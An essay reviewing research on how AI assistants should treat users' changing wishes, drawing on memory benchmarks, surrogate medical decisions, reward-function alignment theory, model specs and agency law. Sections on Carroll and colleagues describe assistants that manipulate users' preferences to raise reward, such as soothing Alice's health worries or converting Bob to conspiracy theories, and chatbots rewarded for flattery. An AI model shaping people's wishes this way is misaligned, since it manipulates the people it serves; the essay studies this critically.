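In HorizonBench a user's tastes change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a change of circumstances. In its main example, a user says he enjoys cycling to work every day. Months later he says he broke his leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. He never mentions cycling again, but an assistant should no longer plan his week around it.

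STALE has 400 such scenarios, and Chao and colleagues test a model on each in three ways. They ask the model directly whether the user still cycles to work. They ask for something on the false assumption that he does, such as a maintenance plan for the bicycle he rides every day. And they ask for something ordinary, such as a commuting plan for the week, without hinting at the problem.

The best existing model in the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. A results table published with the paper's code, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, adds a score for Claude Opus 4.6. The last row below shows CUPMem, the researchers' prototype memory system, which runs on the small model GPT-4o mini.

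| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.8% | 9.5% | 39.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that the old information was outdated when asked directly, but it rarely objected when a request took that information for granted. The model may not check an assumption unless someone draws attention to it. The researchers put each question to it separately, so a correct answer to the direct question doesn't show that the model noticed the change when it wrote the maintenance plan and sided with the earlier self anyway.

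A model can also have the right information and fail to use it. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined open models that answered with an old value after an update. The researchers could still recover the new value from the models' internal activity. They traced the error in two model families to a bias toward old values in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier text influences an answer.

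CUPMem is designed to prevent this by reviewing old memories whenever new information arrives. It marks each one as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain, and the model may use only the valid ones. Without CUPMem, GPT-4o mini scored 8.7%. The system did much better at rejecting false assumptions, but it still failed most ordinary requests, which are probably the most common in daily use.

Later results are hard to compare with these. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), from September, still cites 55.2% as the best model's score. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, adapts the harder half of STALE, in which a change in one part of a user's life undermines a belief about another. In the adapted version, an AI agent leaves a team and returns after its teammates have changed the shared records. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% with the best existing method tested and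 88.8% with the paper's own method, which checks each old memory against what happened during the absence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had averaged only 46% on that half of the original test. The new version is probably easier, so the higher scores don't show how much models have improved.

### Real histories and false alarms

Both tests rely on invented users. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) started instead from more than a million records of what people liked, saved, watched or skipped on social media over 30 days. It identified 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in 200 users. About 77% of these were interests the user kept returning to, 13% were fading and 8% were emerging.

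The researchers then tested whether AI systems stopped relying on short-term interests that had expired, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with various kinds of memory, scored between about 57% and 80%. GPT-5.5 with a written summary of the user did best, relying on the outdated interest in 26% of cases. The same model did worst with a system that retrieves stored facts by topic, relying on the outdated interest in 51% of cases. Such a system can retrieve a fact about a cruise when the user asks about holidays, even if the cruise is over.

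These histories are partly synthetic. To protect privacy, the dataset pools about ten people with similar interests and draws each artificial user from the pool, so some apparent changes in a user's interests may be differences between people. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to write the users' conversations and personalities. Even in a real history, a person may stop watching cooking videos without changing what she cares about.

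Still, most preferences plausibly persist from month to month, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose an assistant detects 80% of real changes and wrongly reports a change after 20% of the events that changed nothing. If 17.5% of events change someone's preferences, as in Li and colleagues' survey, then out of 1,000 events the assistant will correctly report 140 changes and wrongly report 165, so more than half its reports will be false. If it rewrote its notes after each report, it would often discard a preference the person still held, so after most reports it would do better to ask the person.

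STALE does little to measure this mistake. Every scenario contains a belief that has become outdated, so a model that distrusted all old information could do well on the direct questions and those containing false assumptions. HorizonBench measures this mistake better, since 41% of its questions concern unchanged preferences. Xiong and colleagues score rejecting outdated information separately from keeping valid information. In one of their tests, an agent that returned with an empty memory rejected all the outdated information but also lost everything that was still valid.

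### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

Shalowitz and colleagues reported that surrogates correctly guessed what patients would want 68% of the time on average, but accuracy varies widely by situation. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time about treatment in dementia, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random between accepting and refusing treatment.

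*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies that included scenarios of cognitive impairment, reports a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients, with results from 33% to 100%. Its studies also tentatively suggest that discussing preferences helps, although Shalowitz and colleagues' review found no benefit. In one study from 1994, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate, but this may be partly because such families understand each other better in other ways.

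Almost all of this research compares the surrogate's guess with what the patient says while still competent. Shalowitz and colleagues explain that researchers use hypothetical scenarios because they cannot determine which treatments patients want once incapacitated. The 58% therefore measures how well relatives know the earlier self. A daughter who correctly predicted that her mother would enjoy life with dementia and want antibiotics would be counted as wrong if her mother had said, while still well, that she would refuse them.

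### Patient preference predictors

Some ethicists hope that software could predict an incapacitated patient's choices better than relatives can. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate those choices from characteristics such as age, religion and education. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the predictor would need large surveys in which people describe themselves and say what treatment they would want in various situations.

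Researchers have since used machine learning and survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to build a first version of a patient preference predictor. The Technical University of Munich announced it as a proof of concept in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). According to the podcast Code & Cure, it might predict people's wishes about cardiopulmonary resuscitation better than their partners could. That would be useful when a patient arrives unconscious and has no relatives, but doctors may need to know many other wishes too. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that such models ignore how preferences depend on setting, time and relationships.

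A predictor based on surveys also treats a patient as a typical member of her group. To address this, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on text written by or about the patient. The model would predict which treatments she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she is about both. Predicting how she would want others to decide could help when a directive doesn't specify how much leeway a relative has. In 2026, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* still described the personalized predictor as something people might build.

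The most important limitation of a model fine-tuned on a person's writing is that it may predict what their earlier self wanted. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains that a model fine-tuned on someone's emails and blog posts picks up their tone, vocabulary and common views. If the emails are ten years old, the model will pick up the views the person held then. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises a related worry, that a model might predict what a patient now wants for a future illness rather than "the preferences of the future person". It replies that human surrogates have the same limitation. That is fair as a comparison of accuracy, but a relative at the bedside can at least see whether the patient is cheerful or frightened.

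Developers could have models give more weight to a person's recent writing. This would help if she changed her mind while competent and wrote about it. It would help much less with dementia, because many patients write less as the disease advances, so there would be less recent writing to use just as their wishes began to change.

The predictor's supporters intend it to reproduce the earlier self's wishes. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes the original predictor's aim as matching care to the values patients held "when last autonomous". Dworkin might welcome such a prediction as evidence of a patient's critical interests, though he would deny that it could replace an actual decision. Dresser would object that even a perfect prediction of what Margo once wanted leaves out Margo as she is now. This objection has little force when the patient is permanently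 unconscious.

### Noticing a change and giving it authority

HorizonBench and STALE count an answer as correct if it fits the person's newer preferences or circumstances, while research on surrogates and predictors requires it to fit what the person said while competent. A system that learned to meet one standard could fail the other without misunderstanding the person.

The difference between information and authority is easier to see in software. Developers often leave AI coding agents written instructions, which can go out of date when the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested what agents do when an old instruction contradicts the current code. One agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, followed the outdated file in 93.9% of its choices. The researchers then added one sentence stating which source takes precedence and left the old file unchanged.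 Codex's finished code then passed its tests in 100% of runs, up from 78.8%.

The sentence added in HorizonBench stated that the user had changed, while the one added here specified which of two conflicting sources the agent should follow. That instruction was enough to correct the agent's behavior. A developer can easily write one like it because hardly anyone thinks an outdated note should take precedence over the program it describes, but writing one for Margo's doctors would require first taking a side between Dworkin and his critics.

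To test whether models give authority to the right self, researchers would have to state the change so clearly that no model could miss it, and vary the reasons for following the old wish. The user might have only changed her mind, might have asked the assistant months earlier to hold her to a rule even if she later objected, or might have lost the capacity to decide. The researchers would need to justify an answer for each case before they could score a model's reply.

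## Which of a person's successive wishes an AI assistant should follow

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Afterward, she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which of Alice's wishes the assistant should serve. Her first request is a small self-binding directive. She has stated both wishes plainly, so the assistant would face this problem even if it always noticed when its user's wishes changed.

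Carroll and colleagues then suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and that it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, she keeps eating badly without guilt, and she ends up truly satisfied. The Alice who made the first request might be horrified and call this manipulation.

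### Scoring by the initial, current or final self

Developers often train an AI system to maximize a reward function, which scores each of the system's actions by how good the user thinks it is. They usually assume that each user has one fixed function, but Carroll and colleagues let it change. In their model, the user is in some "cognitive state" at every step, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgments. The assistant's action can alter both the world and this state. The same person can therefore score the same action differently in different states, and developers have to decide which state's scores to add up.

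Let *s* be the situation, *a* the assistant's action and *θ* the user's cognitive state. Over *H* steps, numbered from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1, the total score is one of these:

- Initial self: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)
- Current self: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)
- Final self: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

The formulas differ only in the last term, which identifies the self who does the scoring.

In the main example, an assistant can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone for a step turns him back. In his ordinary state, Bob scores each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being left alone at −100 and the theories at 100. If Bob starts in his ordinary state, three steps give these totals:

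| Who does the scoring | Assistant leaves Bob alone | Assistant shows him theories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final Bob | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Over three steps, an assistant that adds up the current self's score at each step and maximizes the total will make Bob a conspiracy theorist, because his two steps of enthusiasm outweigh his one step of dislike. Over two steps it would leave him alone, since converting him would total 0 and leaving him alone would total 20. If the final self does the scoring, the assistant will convert Bob even when there is just one step, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion.

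Letting the initial self decide protects Bob only because he started out disliking the theories. If he already believes them when developers learn his preferences, the assistant will keep showing them to him. If he then loses interest by chance, it will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again from time to time might not help, since by then he would ask for more of the theories.

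An assistant that scores outcomes by the initial self's wishes can also make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of his early ambition to be a poet. Their character Derek has this ambition but does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him to write, but once he lives as a poet he will dislike it, and he will score each step at the time as a loss of 10 points. An assistant following the initial Derek's scores would still push him into poetry and keep him there. After 30 steps, the losses he scored along the way would total about 300 points.

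Following the wishes of Derek's final self works no better. The assistant should then push him to write poetry until the last step, even though he hates writing it, and then stop. Presumably, stopping lets him regain his old ambition, so that his final self approves of the poetry he wrote.

These totals assume that a point means the same to each self, as Pettigrew's weighted average does. Changing Bob's −100 to −1,000, on the grounds that becoming a conspiracy theorist is very bad for him, only delays the result, because the theories then have the higher total from the thirteenth step onward. Carroll and colleagues add that if the ordinary Bob could block the change with a larger penalty, the converted Bob could respond with a larger score of his own, with no natural place to stop.

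### Eight objectives and their weaknesses

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give an assistant. Several refer to what would happen if the assistant did nothing.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The current self at each step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The last self, for every step | Permits any influence the person ends up approving |
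| Initial reward | The first self, for every step | Locks in old wishes and can make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current self, provided the assistant doesn't alter how the person changes | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
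| Myopic reward | The current self, for the next step only | Limits what the assistant can do and still allows some manipulation |
| Privileged reward | One self that developers treat as correct | Someone has to choose that self |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each of whom must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Some existing systems have objectives similar to the riskier ones. A recommender system trained on clicks counts what the user likes at each moment. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to letting the final self decide and can reward flattery.

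Making an assistant ignore the distant future removes some bad incentives, such as the incentive to convert Bob, which brings a benefit only from the third step. But it creates others. Clickbait gets an immediate click and loses the user's trust only later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer time horizons.

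Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which gives every possible self a veto. Neither version of Bob can then impose his tastes on the other, and the assistant leaves him alone. That seems right for Bob, but doing nothing can favor one self over another. If Alice asks for fast food and the assistant does nothing, she doesn't get it, which is what her earlier self wanted. If a user has set up a monthly payment and later asks to stop it, an assistant that does nothing at all sends no more money, so her later wish prevails. The outcome then depends largely on what developers count as doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit can be hard to specify.

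No formula would fully solve this. Carroll and colleagues describe another user, Diana, whose scores are the same as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who would leave Bob alone would let the trainer nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the scores must treat the two alike, so people who treat them differently must be relying on something else, such as the belief that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories are not. The same kind of belief probably explains much of the sympathy for Parfit's young Russian.

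### When the assistant causes the change

The medical debate mostly concerns changes that nobody chose. Margo's doctors did not cause her Alzheimer's disease, so her contentment is evidence about her life, not their methods. But an assistant that talks to Alice every day may have helped produce the wish it now follows. If it treats her satisfaction as proof that it served her well, it is relying on evidence it created, like the imagined drug that makes people grateful for having taken it.

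Human helpers can also change a person's wishes. A psychiatrist can press a patient to want treatment, and a daughter can persuade her mother to move into a nursing home. But an assistant may spend more of the day with a person than either of them does, and its training can reward such influence even if nobody intended it to. Carroll and colleagues count a change as the assistant's influence if the person's wishes develop differently from how they would have if the assistant had done nothing. This includes accidental side effects. The definition is hard to apply to one person, because nobody can observe how that person's wishes would otherwise have developed.

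Even if the assistant caused the change, it doesn't follow that it should obey the earlier Alice. Pettigrew's reluctant parent, whom the government manipulated into adopting a child, may keep the child he has come to love. Alice, too, is still a competent adult who may choose her own dinner. The assistant did wrong when it soothed her worries to make her easier to please, but refusing her order now would not undo that. It could instead tell her plainly what she first asked for and why, and correct anything false it led her to believe about her health.

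### Which changes deserve weight

People's answers also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with their values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, including the patient's number of children, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a different order so that people wouldn't recognize them. The researchers analyzed 404 of the 1,410 participants, those who had passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which spanned up to two weeks.

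On average, these participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed them more often when the choice was hard. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models from different sessions agreed less as more time passed between the sessions, though the trend was weak.

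They then trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. Models trained on a person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures. For many of the unstable participants, predictions also became less accurate as the training answers got older.

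Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in a person's wishes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those caused by tiredness. The two are hard to tell apart in their own data. The most stable participants came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. If they were working out what they thought, a system should follow their later answers, but if they were tired and taking a shortcut, it should follow the earlier ones. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers conclude that systems need to learn people's reasons as well as their choices.

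The study lasted only days and concerned strangers' kidneys, so it provides little evidence of how often people abandon commitments in their own lives. But its conclusion about reasons applies to Alice as much as to patients who write directives. An assistant that knows why she wanted to avoid fast food could better judge whether her reason still applies.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems cannot avoid shaping what people want, and that developers should govern how they do it. They criticize ParetoUD as so cautious that in practice it would often recommend doing nothing. They also object that Carroll and colleagues' model does not separate the layers of a person's preferences: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of their identity, and values. Alice's craving and her resolution to eat well belong to different layers, so they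 are not simply rival tastes.

Kanwal and Tran would let a system improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, only within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence:* it must not create too much conflict between the person's layers of preference.
- *Reflective endorsement:* the person, looking back at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- *Bounded influence:* it may shift the person's preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
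- *Epistemic integrity:* it must not make the factual errors behind the person's preferences worse.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Some of these constraints alone would permit the soothing assistant. Alice looks back with satisfaction, so the assistant passes the test of reflective endorsement, which, like final reward, relies on the final self. The assistant also reduces the conflict between her craving and her commitment to health by weakening the commitment. Kanwal and Tran intend for goals to give way to deeper commitments, but their formula for coherence measures only how much the layers disagree. The limits on influence and on false beliefs would stop the assistant, especially if Alice now thinks her diet is harmless.

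Kanwal and Tran do not specify how much influence is too much, or which baseline to use when a person's existing habits are harmful, as in addiction. They present these as open questions that involve value judgments. The constraints are more useful for deciding how an assistant should behave while a person is changing than for deciding what it should do once she has changed and asks for something new.

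In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than a person's preferences. They think it is unclear what it would mean to align an AI system with someone whose preferences change or conflict. In their view, the people the assistant affects should negotiate and agree on the standards.

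A good human assistant would probably remind Alice of her resolution, perhaps tease her a little, and then order the food if she insisted. The assistant could do this without working out which Alice is the real one. But people can disagree about what a role requires as much as about preferences. Medicine has detailed professional standards, and doctors still disagree about what to do for a patient like Margo. Standards work better for ordinary cases, where most people already agree about how a helper should act.

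### What AI companies have published

AI companies have begun to write such standards. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that its models resolve conflicts between instructions by ranking their sources. OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from developers, who build products on its models, then instructions from users. This ranking doesn't settle Alice's case, because both instructions come from her. For conflicts at the same level, the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* says the February 2025 version puts explicit instructions over implicit ones, then later ones over earlier ones. Alice made both requests explicitly, so the model would follow the later one, her request for fast food.

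Taken literally, the rule that later instructions override earlier ones makes it impossible for a user to bind herself, because her next request would override any instruction to refuse it. But some earlier instructions are about how to interpret later ones. A woman learning Spanish might tell an assistant to answer only in Spanish, even if she begs in English. When she begs as part of the exercise, she may still want the assistant to refuse. If she writes "I'm serious, I need to call an ambulance", she has stopped the exercise. The assistant has to judge whether the later message really cancels the earlier one, and it can't do that from the order of the messages alone.

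*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) generally favors good judgment over strict rules and lists several things that Anthropic's Claude models should consider, including what a user wants right now, their deeper goals, their right to make decisions about their own life, and their long-term well-being. The later Alice could appeal to her immediate wish and her autonomy, and the earlier Alice to her deeper goals and her health.

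Askell and colleagues do not rank these considerations for a case like Alice's, but their examples suggest an answer. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude should voice its concerns and then do as the user wishes. They also want Claude to avoid paternalism. So Claude would probably remind Alice of her earlier request and then help. An earlier wish can still affect how Claude should help. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Askell and colleagues think the situation is different if that person has said they want to improve their skills. They also want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous.

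Users can bind themselves more firmly by using a product designed for it. Both companies let developers limit what users can change, so a developer could build a budgeting app whose assistant won't lift a spending limit until 24 hours after the user asks. If the user wants the limit lifted sooner, the developer's instruction normally outranks her request. This is better than having a general assistant guess which of her wishes to follow, because she can read the terms beforehand, the delay is short, and she can leave the service.

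An assistant that acts on standing instructions can do harm even if the user's wishes haven't changed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists misunderstanding a task as one way an assistant can pursue the wrong goal, and gives the example of an assistant that deletes things after a user asks it to clean up her desktop. The risk is greater with a standing instruction because the user may not be there to notice the mistake.

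### What agency law adds

The law of agency covers cases where one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, as when a broker sells a client's house. In American law, an agent has actual authority to do something only if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. The belief must be reasonable when the agent acts, not just when the principal gave the instruction.

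Suppose a man tells a broker in January to buy him a cottage by the sea. In March, the broker learns that the man has taken a job 500 miles inland. The man hasn't withdrawn the instruction, but the broker should check with him before signing anything. If he is happy to commute, the instruction still holds. Under agency law, an agent should act on what he has reason to believe the principal wants now, and an old instruction is evidence of that until something casts doubt on it. The law therefore doesn't automatically favor either the earlier or the later self.

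A principal can usually revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to. The principal may have to pay damages for breaking the promise, but the agent must stop acting for them. The main exception covers powers that protect someone else's interest, such as a lender's power to sell property that secures a loan. This fits the conclusion that earlier wishes bind a competent person mainly when someone else has a claim on them.

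An agent's authority traditionally ended when the principal lost capacity. The reasoning was that an agent extends the principal's own power to act, and a principal who could no longer make decisions had no such power. Incapacity also left nobody to supervise the agent or end the arrangement. But the rule defeated the purpose of appointing a relative in case of illness, so from the 1950s onward American states passed statutes allowing durable powers of attorney.

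Software is not a legal person, so an AI assistant cannot be an agent in the legal sense or hold a durable power of attorney. The law is still a useful guide to what people can reasonably expect of someone who acts for them. It suggests that an assistant should not keep following an ordinary instruction indefinitely after the person who gave it can no longer supervise the assistant, unless she has arranged for another person to take over.

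### A monthly gift to a church

Ruth tells her assistant to give $200 a month to her church and to refuse if she ever asks it to stop. She knows from past lean years that she tends to cut her giving first. Several years later, one of three things has happened.

**Ruth has left the church but has not mentioned the gift.** The closest medical case is that of AE, the Jehovah's Witness whose refusal of blood lapsed when she turned to Islam, because the refusal was based on her old faith. Ruth may have been giving because of her faith too. But she may also have been giving because the church runs a food bank, or in memory of her husband, and she may want to continue for either reason. In Parfit's terms, the assistant doesn't know whether her wish to give was conditional on her membership.

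If explicit instructions ranked above implicit ones, the assistant would keep making the payments, since Ruth asked for them explicitly and leaving the church is at most an implicit request to end them. Agency law suggests that the assistant should no longer assume she wants them. It can ask her before the next payment is due: "You told me you've left St. Mark's. Do you still want the monthly gift to go there?" AE's doctors didn't have this option, because she could no longer answer when they needed to know what she wanted.

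The assistant should not ask every time Ruth misses a service, though. Most absences change nothing, and a user who is asked constantly may start approving requests without reading them. If Ruth has clearly left and doesn't reply, holding one payment seems better than sending it, since she can easily pay later but may find it awkward to ask for the money back.

**Ruth is competent and asks the assistant to stop.** It should stop, just as doctors follow a competent patient who changes her mind. Ruth's old instruction is a reason to remind her what she said about lean years, and perhaps to ask whether she would rather give less for a while. If she still wants to stop after hearing the reminder, the old instruction is not a reason to keep spending her money.

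Alice's assistant has a somewhat better case for refusing, because she asked it only to withhold its help. If it declines to order a burger, she can order one herself in a minute. To refuse Ruth, her assistant would have to keep taking money from her account against her wishes. The difference disappears if someone depends on an assistant for nearly everything. If a man can't use a phone without an assistant, its refusal to order food may prevent him from getting any.

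If Ruth had wanted to make a commitment she couldn't undo, she could have given the church a lump sum or set up an irrevocable trust. These have formalities that make people stop and think, unlike typing a sentence to an assistant. She may also have made the church a binding pledge. That would give the church a claim against her, but it would be for the two of them to settle, since the assistant made no promise to the church.

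**Ruth has early dementia and asks the assistant to stop.** Her diagnosis alone doesn't show that she lacks capacity, and many people with early dementia can decide about a monthly gift. If Ruth can, her request counts as much as it would have before her diagnosis. Dworkin would probably agree, since he thought people with mild dementia are often still in charge of their lives.

If Ruth can't, the medical tests conflict. Davis would favor the earlier Ruth, who told the assistant to refuse, because she could compare both wishes. But she was thinking of lean years, not dementia, so she probably never considered this conflict. Jaworska would ask what Ruth values now. She may still care about the church but be frightened about money, in which case someone could reassure her, or the church may no longer mean anything to her. By analogy with *Re PW*, a clear request to stop could end the old instruction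 even though she lacks capacity, but the English statute covers only refusals of treatment, not gifts.

The assistant shouldn't choose among these tests, because it can't establish whether Ruth has capacity. Doctors and courts have legal standing to assess that, can examine her, and can be held accountable for mistakes. The assistant has only her messages and can't be sure that she wrote them. If it ignored her request because it judged her incapable, it would be taking away her control over her own money based on a guess.

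The assistant should therefore pause the gift and tell her it has. If she has appointed someone under a durable power of attorney and agreed that the assistant may contact them, it should tell that person too. They can look into why she wants to stop, get an assessment if they need one, and resume the gift if that turns out to be right. Contacting her family without her agreement could expose her to relatives who want to control her money for their own reasons.

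Pausing the gift favors the later Ruth for now. Someone who agrees with Dworkin could object that the gift was one of her critical interests, and that the assistant has abandoned it at the first sign of confusion. But a few missed payments do little damage to a lifetime of giving, and her attorney can make them up. The same reasoning would not support stopping every payment on request. If the assistant canceled Ruth's long-term care insurance when she asked, she might never be able to buy it again. The assistant could reasonably keep the policy in force for a few weeks while it urged her to talk to someone she trusts, as long as it told her that it was doing so and how to cancel the policy herself.

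Unlike a printed form, an assistant can also discuss an instruction with the person giving it. When Ruth first set up the gift, it could have asked why she was giving, what should happen if she left the church, and who should decide if she became too ill to. Her answers would have shown whether she was trying to bind her later self, though not whether she had the authority to, and they would have given her attorney much more guidance than an order to refuse.
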